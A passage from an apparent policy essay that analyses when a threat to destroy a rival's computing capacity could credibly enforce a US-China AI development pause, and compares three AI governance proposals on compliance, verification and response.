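A threat to resume racing stops being credible when a race is too dangerous. Destroying the rival's computing capacity could stop a breakout without starting a race. This resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, except that the threat would support an agreement.

Its credibility depends on how sure a government is that its rival has cheated. In Gan's game, a pause that both sides keep is worth 2.5 to a country before monitoring costs, and letting a rival break out is worth 0.6. Suppose destroying the rival's capacity is worth 2 if the rival was cheating, but only 1 if it was innocent, because attacking an innocent rival would collapse the deal. Suppose also that a war would reduce either value to 0.

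| Chance that destroying the capacity starts a war | How sure the country must be that its rival is cheating |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57% |
| 30% | 69% |
| 50% | 83% |
| 70% or more | The threat isn't credible even if the country is certain |

In the earlier example of false alarms, an alarm from the less accurate method meant a 30 per cent chance that the rival was cheating, which is too low to justify destruction in any row of the table. An alarm from the more accurate method meant a 72 per cent chance, which would justify destruction if the risk of war were 30 per cent but not if it were 50 per cent.

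This is why the critics' question about who interprets ambiguous evidence is important. If the accuser decides, a government that wants to hurt its rival can treat a faulty sensor reading as proof. If both governments must agree, the accused can block any response. A neutral panel could decide, but a country that thought it had only months to stop a breakout might not wait for the panel or accept its answer.

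The choice also affects whether the United States and China would join, because each would be risking its data centres on the other's interpretation of the evidence. The country with more computing capacity would have more to lose from a mistake.

The US-China AI dialogue offers little help with this yet. In his November essay, Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could let a government explain a suspicious event before its rival acted, but it doesn't settle whose explanation should be accepted. The two governments could use the dialogue to test an inspection method on a few ordinary data centres, which would show more about their willingness to accept a deal than further general statements.

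Plan A's weakest condition is participation, because each government would have to risk losing valuable computing capacity through a decision it might not control. The most useful change would be for governments to agree in advance on a short list of observable violations and a fixed response to each. For example, one violation could be refusing inspectors entry to a data centre for more than three days, and the first response could be to cut the site's power. Destruction would follow only if the violation continued.

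Honest countries would sometimes be punished under a list like this, since governments can have other secrets to protect, as Iraq did. The list would also miss violations that leave no such trace. But a mistaken power cut is easy to reverse, and each country would know before signing what could make it lose its data centres.

### The three proposals compared

| Question | Amodei's three steps | White House Accord | Plan A |
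|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply? | Frontier developers in democratic countries, then China | The six signatories | The US and Chinese governments, and the developers they control |
| What would each gain by breaking ranks? | Little in the first step, but a lead over rivals in the second and third | Lower costs and fewer delays from audits | A possible lead during the pause or at the restart |
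| How would others see it? | Evaluators' reports, if they cover the company's pace | Audits by firms the companies choose, and incident reports | Chip counts and inspections, which could miss small sites and better algorithms |
| Who would respond? | Rivals by speeding up, or governments if they pass laws | Perhaps the FTC | The other government, by destroying computing capacity |
| Why would outsiders join? | Trust from customers and recruits, but China gains little from staying behind | Some goodwill, with no penalty for refusing | Fear of an uncontrolled race, if both governments share it |
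| Weakest condition | Compliance in the second step | Compliance, because no violation is clearly defined | Participation, because a rival's mistake could be so costly |
| Most useful change | A law that sets limits, requires evaluators and penalises violations | A common standard with published audit results | Agreed violations with fixed responses that start small |
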